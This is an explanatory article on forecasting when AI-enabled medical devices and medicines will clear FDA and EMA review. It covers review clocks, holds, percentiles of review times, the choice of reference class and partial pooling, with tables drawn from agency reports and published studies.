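# Forecasting when AI products and models will clear regulatory review

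## Which AI products need permission, and what a timing forecast says

In many fields, a company may not sell a product until a public authority permits it. This decision is called a regulatory gate, and some of the best-recorded gates are in medicine. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs and most medical devices that carry more than low risk. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines. A regulatory timing forecast gives probabilities for the dates by which an authority might permit a particular product. The FDA and EMA publish a lot about past reviews, so a forecaster can start from how long similar products took rather than relying only on the applicant's hopes.

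Most AI products that need regulatory permission are medical software. A drug designed with AI goes through the ordinary drug review, because the regulator judges the molecule and its trials, regardless of what software was used to find it. Regulatory reviews of advanced general-purpose AI models are newer, and there are hardly any past cases.

### Which AI products face a gate

The FDA has authority over health software only if the software meets the legal definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the 21st Century Cures Act excluded software from that definition if it supports hospital administration, encourages a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, keeps electronic patient records, or stores or displays certain data. The Act also excluded some software that makes recommendations to doctors, provided, among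 other conditions, that the doctor can independently review the basis for the recommendation. A scheduling tool and a tumour detector could therefore run on much the same neural network, but only the detector would need permission, because of its intended use.

Devices fall into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices are in Class II, which generally requires review before sale, though the FDA can exempt a type of Class II device. In late December 2025, the agency invited comment on a petition from the radiology AI company Harrison.ai for a partial exemption for radiology software (Discoveries in Health Policy blog, *FDA Opens the Door—Again—to Partial 510(k) Exemptions for Radiology AI*, 2025). The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026 (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). One of its reasons was that a single clearance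 does not show that a manufacturer will develop its next device properly. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the news log of the agency's device centre, has a 16 September entry on a Federal Register notice about exemption for radiology detection, diagnosis and triage devices. Anyone forecasting how long a review will take should first check that the device still needs one.

New versions of an existing product are another borderline case. A significant change to a device generally needs a new submission. But a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing future modifications and how the manufacturer will test them. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission.

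The FDA has a review process for generative AI devices, but what an applicant must show is unsettled. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In August the FDA asked for public comment, by 19 October, on how it should review them. One idea in its discussion paper is to test these devices somewhat as doctors are tested, with benchmarks first and clinical confirmation after. Software built on a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) is not necessarily generative, and the FDA has already cleared some. In September DeepHealth announced clearance for such software, which detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

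### The device routes and their official goals

The FDA reviews devices through three main routes. In a 510(k), the applicant shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the "predicate". A De Novo request is for a new type of device that has low to moderate risk and no predicate. If the FDA grants the request, later devices can use that device as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness.

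Device makers pay user fees, and in return the FDA commits to decide a certain share of applications within a certain time. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives these goals:

| Route | Goal for a decision | Share that must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 90 FDA days | 95% |
| De Novo | 150 FDA days | 70% |
| PMA, no advisory committee | 180 FDA days | 90% |
| PMA, with advisory committee | 320 FDA days | 90% |

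The goals in this table are for decisions, which can be refusals. The FDA has to meet them for only a share of applications, so a single application can run late without the agency missing its goal. FDA days count only the time an accepted application is under review at the agency, not the time it is on hold while the applicant answers questions. Holds are common. Carey reports that, under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis, the FDA had put on hold every 510(k) it cleared over several years. For this reason, the fee agreement has a separate goal for average total time, which includes the applicant's time. That goal is 112 days for 510(k)s received in fiscal year 2025.

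The FDA measures its review performance by receipt cohort, which is all the applications that arrived in one fiscal year, whether or not they have been decided. Its fiscal year begins on 1 October. By 30 September 2025, the agency had decided 3,063 of the 3,131 510(k)s in the 2024 cohort within its time goal and 37 late, and 31 were pending. In the 2025 cohort, 1,550 of 3,465 were still pending on that date. Averaging review times for only the finished cases in the 2025 cohort would make reviews look faster than they are, because the slow ones had not finished.

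The FDA also leaves out of its published cohorts any applications that closed without a decision, such as withdrawals. For 2024 it counts 3,477 510(k)s at the stage of its first substantive response to the applicant but only 3,131 at the decision stage. Because only the decision count includes applications handled by outside reviewers, at least 346 applications, about a tenth, presumably dropped out in between. Omitting them hardly affects a measure of the agency's punctuality, but it matters a lot for estimating the chance that a device will be cleared.

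### How many AI devices, and by which route

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, copied the whole list on 15 October 2026 and found 1,614 entries, with decisions up to the end of June. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through the 510(k) pathway, 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA. Radiology accounts for 76.2% of the entries. Yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

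Without other information, expect a product to take the 510(k) route, though this assumption is less reliable outside radiology. Only 1.5% of radiology entries used De Novo or PMA, compared with 11.2% of other entries. Alshahrani thinks this is probably because radiology accumulated predicates early. In 2018, for example, the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery. The grant created a product code that 85 later 510(k) clearances have used.

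The list has limits as a source for forecasts. Each entry is an authorisation, not a product, so the 1,614 entries cover only about 1,195 distinct devices, and the company Aidoc has 35 entries for six product names. About a quarter are scanners and other imaging systems with AI inside. The FDA finds entries mainly by searching public documents for AI-related terms, does not claim the list is complete, and adds some devices late. The bigger problems for forecasting are that the list contains only successful applications and gives decision dates but not submission dates. Review times for AI devices therefore have to come from other FDA records.

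### The drug routes

The FDA aims to act on a standard application for a new drug or biological product within ten months, and on a priority application within six. Priority review is for products that would significantly improve the treatment, diagnosis or prevention of a serious condition. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the count starts only after a 60-day filing check, so the target is about twelve months from submission for a standard application and eight for a priority one. The resulting deadline is the goal date, which investors often call the PDUFA date after the Prescription Drug User Fee Act.

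By that date the FDA may approve the drug or send a complete response letter, which says it will not approve the application in its present form. The company can then fix the application and resubmit it. The agency aims to act on the resubmission within two months if the changes are minor and within six if they are larger. The FDA lists these goals for biological products, and the goals for other drugs are the same. A drug's possible approval dates therefore tend to form two clusters, one around the goal date and a later, more spread-out one in case the FDA does not approve the application the first time.

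The EMA's centralised procedure leads to one authorisation for the whole European Union. The agency's committee for human medicines, the CHMP, has up to 210 active days to assess an application, or 150 under accelerated assessment. EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* sets out the sequence. By day 120 the committee sends its questions and the clock stops, usually for three months. By day 180 it sends any remaining issues, and the clock usually stops for another month. By day 210 it adopts an opinion. Including these pauses, the process normally takes around a year.

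The EMA's opinion is a recommendation, and the European Commission makes the binding decision, usually within about two months. A company has 15 days to request a re-examination of the opinion. The re-examination can add up to 60 active days and allows no new evidence. Most AI devices do not go through the EMA, because in the European Union devices are assessed by notified bodies, which can be private or public.

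### A forecast is a distribution over dates

A timing forecast gives the probability F(t) that approval has come by day t, for every t. "We expect clearance in June" is a poor forecast, even if June turns out to be right, because it doesn't say how likely approval in April or October is. F starts near zero and never falls. It may not reach 100%, because the regulator may refuse or the company may withdraw. If q is the probability that approval never comes, F levels off at 1 − q.

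In an invented example, the FDA cleared nine of ten applications, after 60, 90, 110, 120, 140, 150, 180, 260 and 420 days, and the applicant withdrew the tenth. The median is the day by which half of the ten had been cleared, which is day 140, when the fifth clearance came. Likewise, the 80th percentile is day 260 and the 90th is day 420. There is no 95th percentile because only nine of the ten were ever cleared, and a forecast that gives a date for it fails to account for the withdrawal.

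The nine clearances took 170 days on average, a month more than the median, because the distribution is skewed. A review cannot take less than zero days but can last a year or more, so slow cases raise the average and no equally extreme fast cases offset them. If the slowest application had taken 780 days instead of 420, the average would have risen to 210 and the median would not have changed. The answer to a question such as "will it happen within 180 days?" is the share of applications that cleared in that time, seven of ten, or 70%, rather than the average or the median. Leaving out the withdrawn application would raise this share to seven of nine, or 78%, and the error grows with more withdrawals.

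### How the wording changes the answer

Suppose a company sends the FDA a 510(k) on 3 February 2027. The file is incomplete, and the FDA accepts it only after an amendment arrives on 2 March. The agency clears the device on 20 August, and sales begin on 5 October. Clearance took 198 days from the first filing but 171 calendar days from the amendment, which is when FDA days begin, so whether it came within 180 days depends on the start date used. A forecast that the device would be "through" by 30 September would be right if that meant cleared and wrong if it meant on sale.

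The FDA's classification of a type of machine-learning software for measuring medical images has applied since 24 February 2023, but the order recording it took effect on 17 June 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). The question of when the FDA classified this software therefore has two defensible answers, more than three years apart.

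In November 2026 Harrison.ai announced an FDA breakthrough designation for software that drafts radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)). This designation gives a company closer contact with reviewers and priority in the queue, but does not allow it to sell the product. It might still count under a loosely worded question about "FDA recognition" or an "FDA green light".

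A usable question therefore specifies the product and its intended use, the authority, and the exact decision that counts. The deadline is either a calendar date or a number of days from a stated event. The question also specifies which record will settle it, such as the decision date in the FDA's public database, and whether a second application counts if the first fails.

If the company has not filed yet, the question must make clear whether it assumes filing. Otherwise, two forecasters with the same beliefs could give different answers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company files tomorrow and a 40% chance that it never files, and that the ten invented cases are a fair guide. The chance of clearance within 180 days is then 70% if the company files, but 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, overall.

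The question's wording should also cover the case in which the regulator drops the clearance requirement. If the FDA had granted Harrison.ai's petition, some radiology software could have gone on sale without new clearance. The correct answer to "will the FDA clear it by December?" would then have been no, even if hospitals were already using the product.

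## Agency days, applicant days and calendar days

The FDA decides nearly all 510(k)s within 90 FDA days, which exclude time an application spends on hold. By 30 June 2026 the agency had decided 3,377 of the 510(k)s it received in fiscal year 2025, and it decided 3,331 of them (98.6%) within 90 FDA days, according to FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). This doesn't mean that the FDA will clear a 510(k) filed on 1 March by June. If the application spends four months on hold, the decision can take seven months and still count as on time.

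### When the device clock starts, stops and restarts

The FDA guidance *FDA and Industry Actions on Premarket Notification (510(k)) Submissions* (2022) explains how the agency counts review time. The time limits come from *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, a letter recording what the agency agreed with device makers in return for their fees.

Within 15 calendar days of receiving a 510(k), the FDA tells the company whether it has accepted the file for review. Day zero is the day the file arrived or, if something was missing, the day the company supplied it. Of the fiscal 2025 applications that went through this check, 7.2% failed at the first attempt, compared with 3.4% at the radiology office.

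Reviewers then assess the whole file, and the FDA aims to contact the company about the file's substance by day 60. It may clear the device, or it may find only minor points, which reviewers settle with the company while the clock runs. Otherwise it sends a request for additional information, and the clock stops that day.

The clock resumes from where it stopped when the FDA receives a complete response, meaning one that answers every question. The regulation gives companies 30 days to respond, but in practice the FDA allows 180 calendar days without an extension request. If a complete response has not arrived by then, the agency treats the application as withdrawn and lists it in its tables as a deletion. Otherwise, the count ends when the FDA clears the device or refuses to.

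Here is how an invented application filed on 1 March 2027 might go:

| Date | Event | FDA days so far | Applicant days so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The FDA receives a complete 510(k) | 0 | 0 |
| 28 April | The FDA requests additional information | 58 | 0 |
| 6 August | The company sends a complete response | 58 | 100 |
| 7 September | The FDA clears the device | 90 | 100 |

The FDA met its goal, and clearance took 190 calendar days. If the company had taken its full 180 days and responded on 25 October, the FDA could have granted clearance on 26 November and still met its goal.

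Applicant days count the time the FDA spent waiting for the company to respond, whether or not the company caused the delay. A company may need five months because it did too little testing, or because the FDA asked for a study that the company had no reason to expect. Readers cannot tell from the tables which of these happened.

### What the radiology office's record implies for a March filing

The FDA's Office of Radiological Health is the best single source for AI devices, since radiology accounts for about three quarters of the entries on the agency's AI list. Its figures do not separate AI software from ordinary scanners and other imaging equipment, so they only approximate the figures for AI devices.

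The office accepted 497 of the 510(k)s that arrived in fiscal 2025. By 30 June 2026 it had decided 461 of them, every one within 90 FDA days. Seven were still pending, and one of those had already passed 90 FDA days, so the final record will not be perfect. The FDA gives these times for the 461 decisions:

| | Mean | 20th percentile | 40th | 60th | 80th | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA days | 78 | 72 | 85 | 88 | 89 | 90 |
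| Applicant days | 72 | 8 | 36 | 80 | 147 | 185 |
| Total days | 150 | 86 | 122 | 166 | 231 | 275 |

For a complete application that the FDA receives on 1 March, the bottom row implies a 20% chance of a decision by 26 May, 40% by 1 July, 60% by 14 August and 80% by 18 October. This assumes that the application is like the earlier ones and gets a decision. The slowest case in the table, if received on the same day, would have finished on 1 December.

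The end of May is day 91, so the chance of a decision before June is between 20% and 40%. If decisions were spread evenly between the 20th and 40th percentiles, the chance would be 23%. It is probably a little higher, because decisions bunch up just before day 90. The chance of clearance is slightly lower than the chance of a decision, since five of the 461 decisions were refusals and another 29 accepted applications were withdrawn or deleted. The original argument made clearance by June seem nearly certain, but a reasonable estimate is about one in four.

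The number of review cycles helps explain the gap. Each request for additional information ends a cycle, so an application with one request goes through two. Radiology applications in this cohort averaged 1.82 cycles. If none went through more than two, 82% received a request. Predicting clearance by June is therefore nearly the same as predicting that the FDA will send no request, which happens in perhaps one case in five.

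The radiology office made its first substantive contact within 60 FDA days in 493 of 496 cases, which means by the end of April for a March filing. If the office hasn't requested more information by then, clearance by the end of May is likely. If it has, the company would have to respond very quickly to get clearance in June.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from applicant days. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles, FDA days range from 72 to 89, while applicant days range from 8 to 147. Better information about the agency's punctuality would hardly improve the forecast, but knowing whether the company already has the data reviewers usually ask for would help much more.

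Radiology reviews have also slowed, even though the office still finishes them on time. Their average total time rose from 135 days for applications received in fiscal 2023 to 142 for 2024 and 150 for 2025, and the office made all of those decisions within 90 FDA days. FDA days and applicant days both increased. The averages across all device offices showed no such trend, at 141, 144 and 141 days. The office had decided fewer than half of the fiscal 2026 radiology applications, so their average of 97 days so far overrepresents quick reviews, which finish first.

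AI devices outside radiology go to other offices, where review times differ. The cardiovascular office averaged 154 days for fiscal 2025, not much longer than radiology's average. But its 80th percentile was 256 days, and 13.5% of its decisions were refusals, compared with 1.1% in radiology.

### Why percentiles of the parts do not add up

Adding separate forecasts of FDA days and applicant days gives the right total for averages but not for percentiles. The averages, 78 FDA days and 72 applicant days, add up to the average total of 150. In the radiology table, the 20th percentiles of the two parts add up to 80 days, but the 20th percentile of total time is 86. The 80th percentiles add up to 236 days, but the 80th percentile of total time is 231.

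Those errors are small enough to ignore. For De Novo requests received in fiscal 2025 they are not:

| De Novo requests, all offices | 20th percentile | 40th | 60th | 80th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA days | 75 | 148 | 150 | 150 |
| Applicant days | 94 | 166 | 178 | 181 |
| Sum of the two rows | 169 | 314 | 328 | 331 |
| Actual total days | 236 | 256 | 300 | 328 |

The sum is 67 days too short at the 20th percentile and 58 days too long at the 40th, because the request with the fewest FDA days may not also have the fewest applicant days. Suppose one request takes 75 FDA days and 180 applicant days, and another takes 150 and 90. The shorter FDA time and the shorter applicant time add up to 165 days, but the requests take 255 and 240 days in total.

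The first of those invented requests probably resembles some real ones. For De Novo requests, unlike 510(k)s, the FDA counts withdrawals and deletions as decisions, and ten of the 50 decisions in this cohort were deletions. If reviewers send their questions around day 75 and the company doesn't answer within its 180 days, the file closes after about 255 days, most of them applicant days. That would explain why the 40th percentile of total time is 256 days. The FDA made 92% of this cohort's decisions within 150 FDA days, but because of how it counts decisions, that figure includes requests that ended without permission to sell the device. Only 28 of the 50 decisions were grants.

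A forecaster who needs only the finishing date should use the row for total days. For modeling the stages separately, as with a review already under way, it is better to take agency days and applicant days from the same past application. This keeps a short agency review paired with its own hold.

### The total-time goals, and how fiscal 2023 met its goal

The goals for average total time count the days on hold, unlike the 90-day goal. Fee agreements have set some goals in total calendar days since 2012, according to FDAnews' *FDA Details Time Clock Strategies for PMAs, 510(k)s in Draft Guidance*. Companies and the FDA share responsibility for these goals because each controls part of the time.

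| Fiscal year of receipt | Goal for average 510(k) total time | Official average | Plain average in the quarterly tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 128 days | 127 (met) | 141 |
| 2024 | 124 days | 139 (missed) | 144 |
| 2025 | 112 days | not yet final | 141 so far |

The official averages come from the FDA's fiscal 2025 report to Congress. The 2023 figure is 14 days below the plain average, mainly because it excludes slow applications but no fast ones. Under the definitions at the back of the FDA's commitment letter, the fiscal 2023 calculation left out every application with a single hold of more than 180 days, and then the slowest 5% of the rest. For example, if 19 applications average 130 days and a twentieth takes 400, dropping the slowest lowers the average from 143.5 days to 130.

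From fiscal 2024, the formula drops the slowest 2% and the fastest 2% and keeps every other application that got a decision. The official average rose by 12 days between 2023 and 2024, while the plain average rose by only two, so most of the apparent slowdown came from the change in formula. The two averages also cover slightly different applications, since the official one includes 510(k)s that outside reviewers handled and some from the FDA's biologics centre, but that was true in both years.

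The FDA will almost certainly miss the 112-day goal for fiscal 2025. It calculates the official average once 99% of a cohort has a decision, and about 97% had one by the end of June 2026. The calculation will exclude the slowest 2%, but even if each of those had taken 529 days, the longest time in the cohort, the rest would still average more than 130 days.

These goals have been poor predictions. In 2016 the FDA and industry agreed to cut the average 510(k) time to 108 days by fiscal 2022, according to FDAnews' *New Details Surface on MDUFA IV Reauthorization Commitments* (2016). The next agreement started at 128 days. The draft of the following one, FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, also starts at 128 and reaches 112 in its last year. Actual times have stayed well above 128 days. BTIG analysts found an average of roughly 156 days for devices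 cleared in the first half of 2026, according to MedTech Dive (2026). They grouped devices by clearance date, so their average includes slow applications from earlier years.

The official average is also the wrong starting point for forecasting a single application, because it leaves out the slowest cases and a company can't know in advance that its own application won't be one of them. Leaving those cases out may still be a fair way to judge an agency.

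### Clock-stops at the EMA

Like the FDA's 90 days, the EMA's 210-day limit for assessing a medicine covers only active days, so it leaves out time when the clock is stopped. In 2023 the assessment of a new medicine took an average of 204 active days, plus 198 days of clock-stops, according to EMA's *Improving efficiency of approval process for new medicines in the EU*. That makes 402 days, or about 13 months, before the European Commission's decision. In 2022 the averages were 196 active days and 205 days of clock-stops.

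The stops are also much longer than the four months the EMA describes as usual, because of extensions. In 2023, 42% of companies asked for more time to answer questions, and the EMA says this was because their data were not mature enough when they applied.

The agency's committees introduced a standard form for extension requests in April 2024 and have applied the existing rules more strictly since July 2024. They no longer grant extra time to fix an immature application or to deal with a problem the company could have foreseen. This should shorten clock stops, so the 2023 average may be too long for an application today. It is less clear that more medicines will be approved sooner, because a company that cannot get an extension might respond with weaker data, withdraw, or delay applying.

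Clock-stops also account for most of the EMA's reputation for being slower than the FDA. Kerstin Vokinger, Miquel Serra-Burriel and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *Annals of Internal Medicine* study, described in Pink Sheet's *Watching The Clock Stop*, of 241 drugs that the United States, the European Union and Switzerland all approved between 2011 and 2020. Excluding clock-stops, the EMA was on average 6% slower than the FDA. Including them, it was 29% slower, and the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, was 39% slower.

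The study also found that clock-stops explained about 74% of the variation in total review time. Clock-stops are part of that total and can run much longer than active review, which is limited to 210 days, so they would explain most of the variation almost automatically. The figure doesn't show that shorter stops would leave everything else unchanged, since reviewers might need more active days to deal with poorer answers. It is still useful to a forecaster because it locates the uncertainty in the same part of the review as the radiology table does.

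*An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* found a much larger gap in total time. For drugs approved from 2019 to 2021, it gives these medians:

| | Total approval time | Agency's own assessment time |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | 244 days | 184 days |
| EMA | 428 days | 218 days |
| Swissmedic | 447 days | 194 days |

In this comparison, the European route takes 75% longer than the FDA, compared with 29% in the *Annals* study. One likely reason is that the two agencies had approved different sets of drugs, while Vokinger and colleagues compared the same drugs at both agencies. For a company applying to both agencies with one drug, the 29% figure is the better guide to how far apart the two decisions will be. In both studies, the agencies' own working times are fairly close. Both cover only approved drugs, so neither gives the chance of approval.

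### The FDA's drug clock does not stop for questions

FDA drug reviewers also send questions during a review, but the clock keeps running towards the goal date while the company answers. The device agreement uses both systems, because it also covers a few biological products, and the FDA sets its goals for those in months from receipt, with no allowance for holds.

The FDA may instead extend the goal date by three months if the company sends a major amendment, such as a substantial new set of data. A goal date of 15 March 2027 would become 15 June. High-risk devices can have both holds and extensions. When a company sends an unrequested major amendment to a PMA before the FDA's first substantive contact, the agency extends its review clock by the number of FDA days already used, so an amendment on day 60 adds 60 days.

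For drugs, the applicant's time mostly falls between review cycles, when a company that has received a complete response letter takes as long as it needs to resubmit. Among the approved drugs in the Swissmedic evaluation, 14 of 149 at the FDA went through more than one assessment cycle, compared with all 107 at the EMA. Forecasters therefore have to allow for at least one pause of uncertain length in a typical EMA review. For an FDA drug review, they can usually start with the goal date and estimate the probability of a second cycle separately.

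### Which clock to forecast

Calendar time from filing is the right measure for a question about a date, such as whether a device will have clearance by 30 September. The FDA's total days are close to this, but they exclude any time spent fixing a submission that failed the acceptance check.

FDA days are the right measure for questions about the agency's own performance. A reasonable forecast that the FDA will decide a given 510(k) within its 90-day goal is well above 90%, provided the application reaches a decision. For questions about whether the agency will meet its total-time goal, the right measure is the official formula, with its exclusions.

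The most useful clock for a review in progress depends on the stage of the review. For the invented application in the table above, the best guide in March is the distribution of total days, which stretches from May to December. Once the FDA has sent its request on 28 April, the forecast depends on how long the company will take to respond, and the 180-day limit makes 25 October the latest date for that response. When the complete response arrives on 6 August, 32 FDA days remain before the goal. Only the FDA's time is then left to forecast, so the argument that failed in March now works. Given the radiology office's record, a decision by 7 September is very likely, though it might still be a refusal.

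Outsiders can do this only if the company discloses the request and its response. If they know only that the device hasn't been cleared after 100 days, they can infer that a hold has probably occurred, but not whether it has ended.

The EMA's official timetable is a good guide to the active periods, but forecasters need to estimate the clock stops separately. If a company announces that it has answered the day-120 questions, at most 60 active days remain until day 180, when the clock usually stops again. A forecast for an EMA opinion should allow for that second stop. A forecast for the authorisation should also add the Commission's time, which had a median of 57 days in the Swissmedic evaluation.

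## Choosing past cases to compare with

The one-in-four estimate for clearance by June comes from treating the application like past radiology 510(k)s. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class. They use it to get a starting distribution before they consider what is unusual about the product. But a product belongs to many reference classes, and each can lead to a different estimate.

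UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, shows how much the answers can differ. The FDA received UpDoc's 510(k) on 29 September 2025. The app's entry in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists clinical chemistry as the review panel but anaesthesiology as the medical specialty, because the app comes under a regulation for lung-function calculators. A forecaster could have compared UpDoc with any of the groups below. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2024 figure, and *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the others.

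| Reference class | Past cases | Median days to authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices cleared by 510(k), 1995 to 2024 | 925 | 134 |
| AI devices cleared by 510(k) in 2024 | 159 | 151 |
| AI devices with labels that specify adults | 272 | 158 |
| AI devices in anaesthesiology | 9 | 275 |
| AI devices in clinical chemistry | 8 | 285 |

The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December, after 85 days. About a quarter of the 925 devices in the top row took 87 days or less, so by that standard the review was quick but not unusual. For the eight clinical chemistry devices, the 25th percentile was 178 days, so a forecaster who started from that group would have been surprised. It would take a record of many forecasts, rather than one result, to show which class was the better choice.

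### Origins of the problem

The logician John Venn described what philosophers now call the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with consumption. Both statistics can be true, but an Englishman with consumption can't tell from them whether to go. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This helps when one class sits inside another, but not when the classes merely overlap, as in Venn's example. It also leaves open how many cases make a statistic reliable.

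Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo brought the idea into forecasting with *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They contrasted an inside view, which works from the details of a plan, with an outside view, which starts from how similar projects turned out. Kahneman had once worked on a team writing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months but took another eight years. After they gave their estimates, a curriculum expert on the team recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years.

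The curriculum expert shared his team's optimistic estimate and thought of the other teams only when someone asked. A company that expects clearance in 90 days because its file is strong may be making the same mistake. Those other teams were an obvious reference class for the curriculum project, but for an AI device, the forecaster has to choose one.

### Measured review times for AI devices

The best starting figures come from two peer-reviewed studies based on the FDA's list of AI devices and the date each application arrived. Ranges in brackets cover the middle half of cases.

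| Route | Devices to November 2024 | Median days | Devices authorised in 2024 | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 925 | 134 (87–210) | 159 | 151 |
| De Novo | 23 | 264 (149–364) | 9 | 372 |
| PMA | 4 | 349 (230–398) | 0 | – |
| All routes | 952 | 135 (87–216) | 168 | 162 (106–230) |

Zapotoczny and colleagues produced the figures up to November 2024, and Almarie and colleagues produced those for 2024 alone. Both studies cover only successful applications. The 925 510(k) submissions took between 7 and 722 days.

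The De Novo medians are based on few devices. *Beyond the 510(k)* (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024) uses a larger sample of 374 De Novo requests, for devices of every kind, from 1997 to August 2023. The median time to decision was 309 days and the mean was 338. Times ranged from under a month to more than 30 months, and two of the quickest decisions, at 28 and 33 days, were for Apple Watch heart-rhythm features.

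The available counts for 2025 and 2026 come from Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions. Its *2025 Year in Review* (2025) covers 295 AI clearances from January to November 2025, with a median of 142 days. About 24% took less than 90 days and 22% took more than 200. The firm used AI to identify the devices and warns that it may have missed some. Its median is consistent with the radiology office's record for applications received in fiscal 2025, where the median is between 122 and 166 days.

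The 510(k) figures combine two different kinds of application. A Traditional 510(k) is the ordinary kind, while a Special 510(k) covers certain changes to a company's own cleared device, and the FDA aims to decide it within 30 days. In Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), the median was 170.5 days for Traditional 510(k)s and 29 days for the 12 Specials. One of the Specials extended brain-scan software to adolescents. A forecaster who knows which kind a company filed should use that information before anything else in this section.

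Mixing Special and Traditional applications also distorts comparisons between years. In 2024, 20 of the 159 clearances were Specials. If all 20 finished sooner than the typical Traditional application, the Traditional median was at about the 56th percentile of the whole group, or roughly 165 days rather than the overall median of 151. The 170.5 days for spring 2026 would then be only slightly slower than 2024.

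### Specialty and children's devices

Times vary by medical specialty too. These are the other specialties with at least eight devices in the count by Zapotoczny and colleagues:

| Specialty | Devices | Median days | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 723 | 127 | 84–197 |
| Cardiology | 99 | 153 | 107–266 |
| Neurology | 34 | 149 | 103–203 |
| Haematology | 18 | 245 | 135–316 |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 14 | 129 | 29–253 |
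| Ophthalmology | 10 | 162 | 88–226 |
| Pathology | 8 | 260 | 98–269 |

Almarie and colleagues also found faster reviews for radiology in 2024, with a median of 146 days and significantly longer times in other specialties. Part of the gap exists because the slower De Novo and PMA routes are much more common outside radiology. The specialty figures combine all routes, so someone who knows that a haematology device is a 510(k) should expect less than 245 days.

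The 42 devices with labels for patients under 18 had a median of 162 days, against 134 for the other 510(k) and De Novo devices. The difference just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049), but much of it may come from the devices' specialties, or from whatever leads a company to specify an age range at all. Adding four weeks to the forecast for any children's device may therefore not be justified. Only 43% of the 42 devices are in radiology, compared with 76% of all AI devices, and 31% are in neurology. Devices whose labels specify adult ages took almost as long as the children's devices, with a median of 158 days, though 35 devices are in both groups. Devices with a general label such as "all ages" had a median of 107 days, and 91% of those are in radiology.

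### Why studies of the same list disagree

One study found a median review time for 510(k)s of 134 days over nearly thirty years, and the other found 151 days for 2024 alone. Almarie and colleagues write that review times were shorter in 2024 than in earlier years, but the two studies together suggest they were longer. The median across all routes was 162 days in 2024 and 135 days for the whole period to November 2024. How far back to take cases depends on whether the review process has changed.

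The list itself also changes. *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026), a guide by the vendor IntuitionLabs, compares studies that counted 903, 1,016 and 1,357 entries with its own count of 1,614 in September 2026. It attributes the differences to the date of each count. That is mostly right, but the date of the newest decision does not by itself identify a version of the list. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 952 entries in November 2024, but the study that counted 1,016 used data that ended earlier, on 27 September 2024. This is probably because the FDA adds some devices late. Almarie and colleagues copied the list in May 2025, so their 168 devices probably leave out some that the FDA authorised in 2024 and listed afterwards.

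Studies can also count authorisations or distinct devices, which are fewer. Authorisations are the right unit for review times, since each one had its own review. But a class with many repeat applications will show shorter review times than a newcomer should expect, particularly if many were Specials. Of the 372 companies in the count by Zapotoczny and colleagues, 228 had only one device, while six large companies accounted for nearly a quarter of all entries.

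### Similar cases or many cases

A narrow class resembles the product more closely but has fewer cases, so chance affects its median more. The size of that effect is easy to estimate. Review times are skewed, so it is best to work with their natural logarithms, which are closer to a bell curve. On that scale, the middle half of AI 510(k)s, from 87 to 210 days, implies a standard deviation of about 0.65. The standard error of a class's average is then 0.65 divided by the square root of the number of cases:

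- For the 925 510(k)s it is 0.02, or about 2%.
- For 34 neurology devices it is 0.11, or about 12%.
- For eight clinical chemistry devices it is 0.23, or about 26%.

So a clinical chemistry median of 285 days could easily be off by 60 or 70 days by chance alone. A larger class is less affected by chance, but it may include cases unlike the one being forecast. If clinical chemistry reviews really do take longer, a forecast based mainly on radiology will be too short, even with another thousand radiology cases.

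Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It pulls the average of the small class towards that of the larger one, and pulls harder when the small class has few cases:

m = w × m(small) + (1 − w) × m(large), where w = n / (n + k)

Here m(small) and m(large) are the average log times in the two classes, and n is the number of cases in the small class. The constant k is the value of n at which the two averages get equal weight. It equals the variance of log times within a class divided by the variance of the true averages between classes. So k is high when specialties hardly differ and low when they differ a lot, in which case even a few cases give the small class's average substantial weight.

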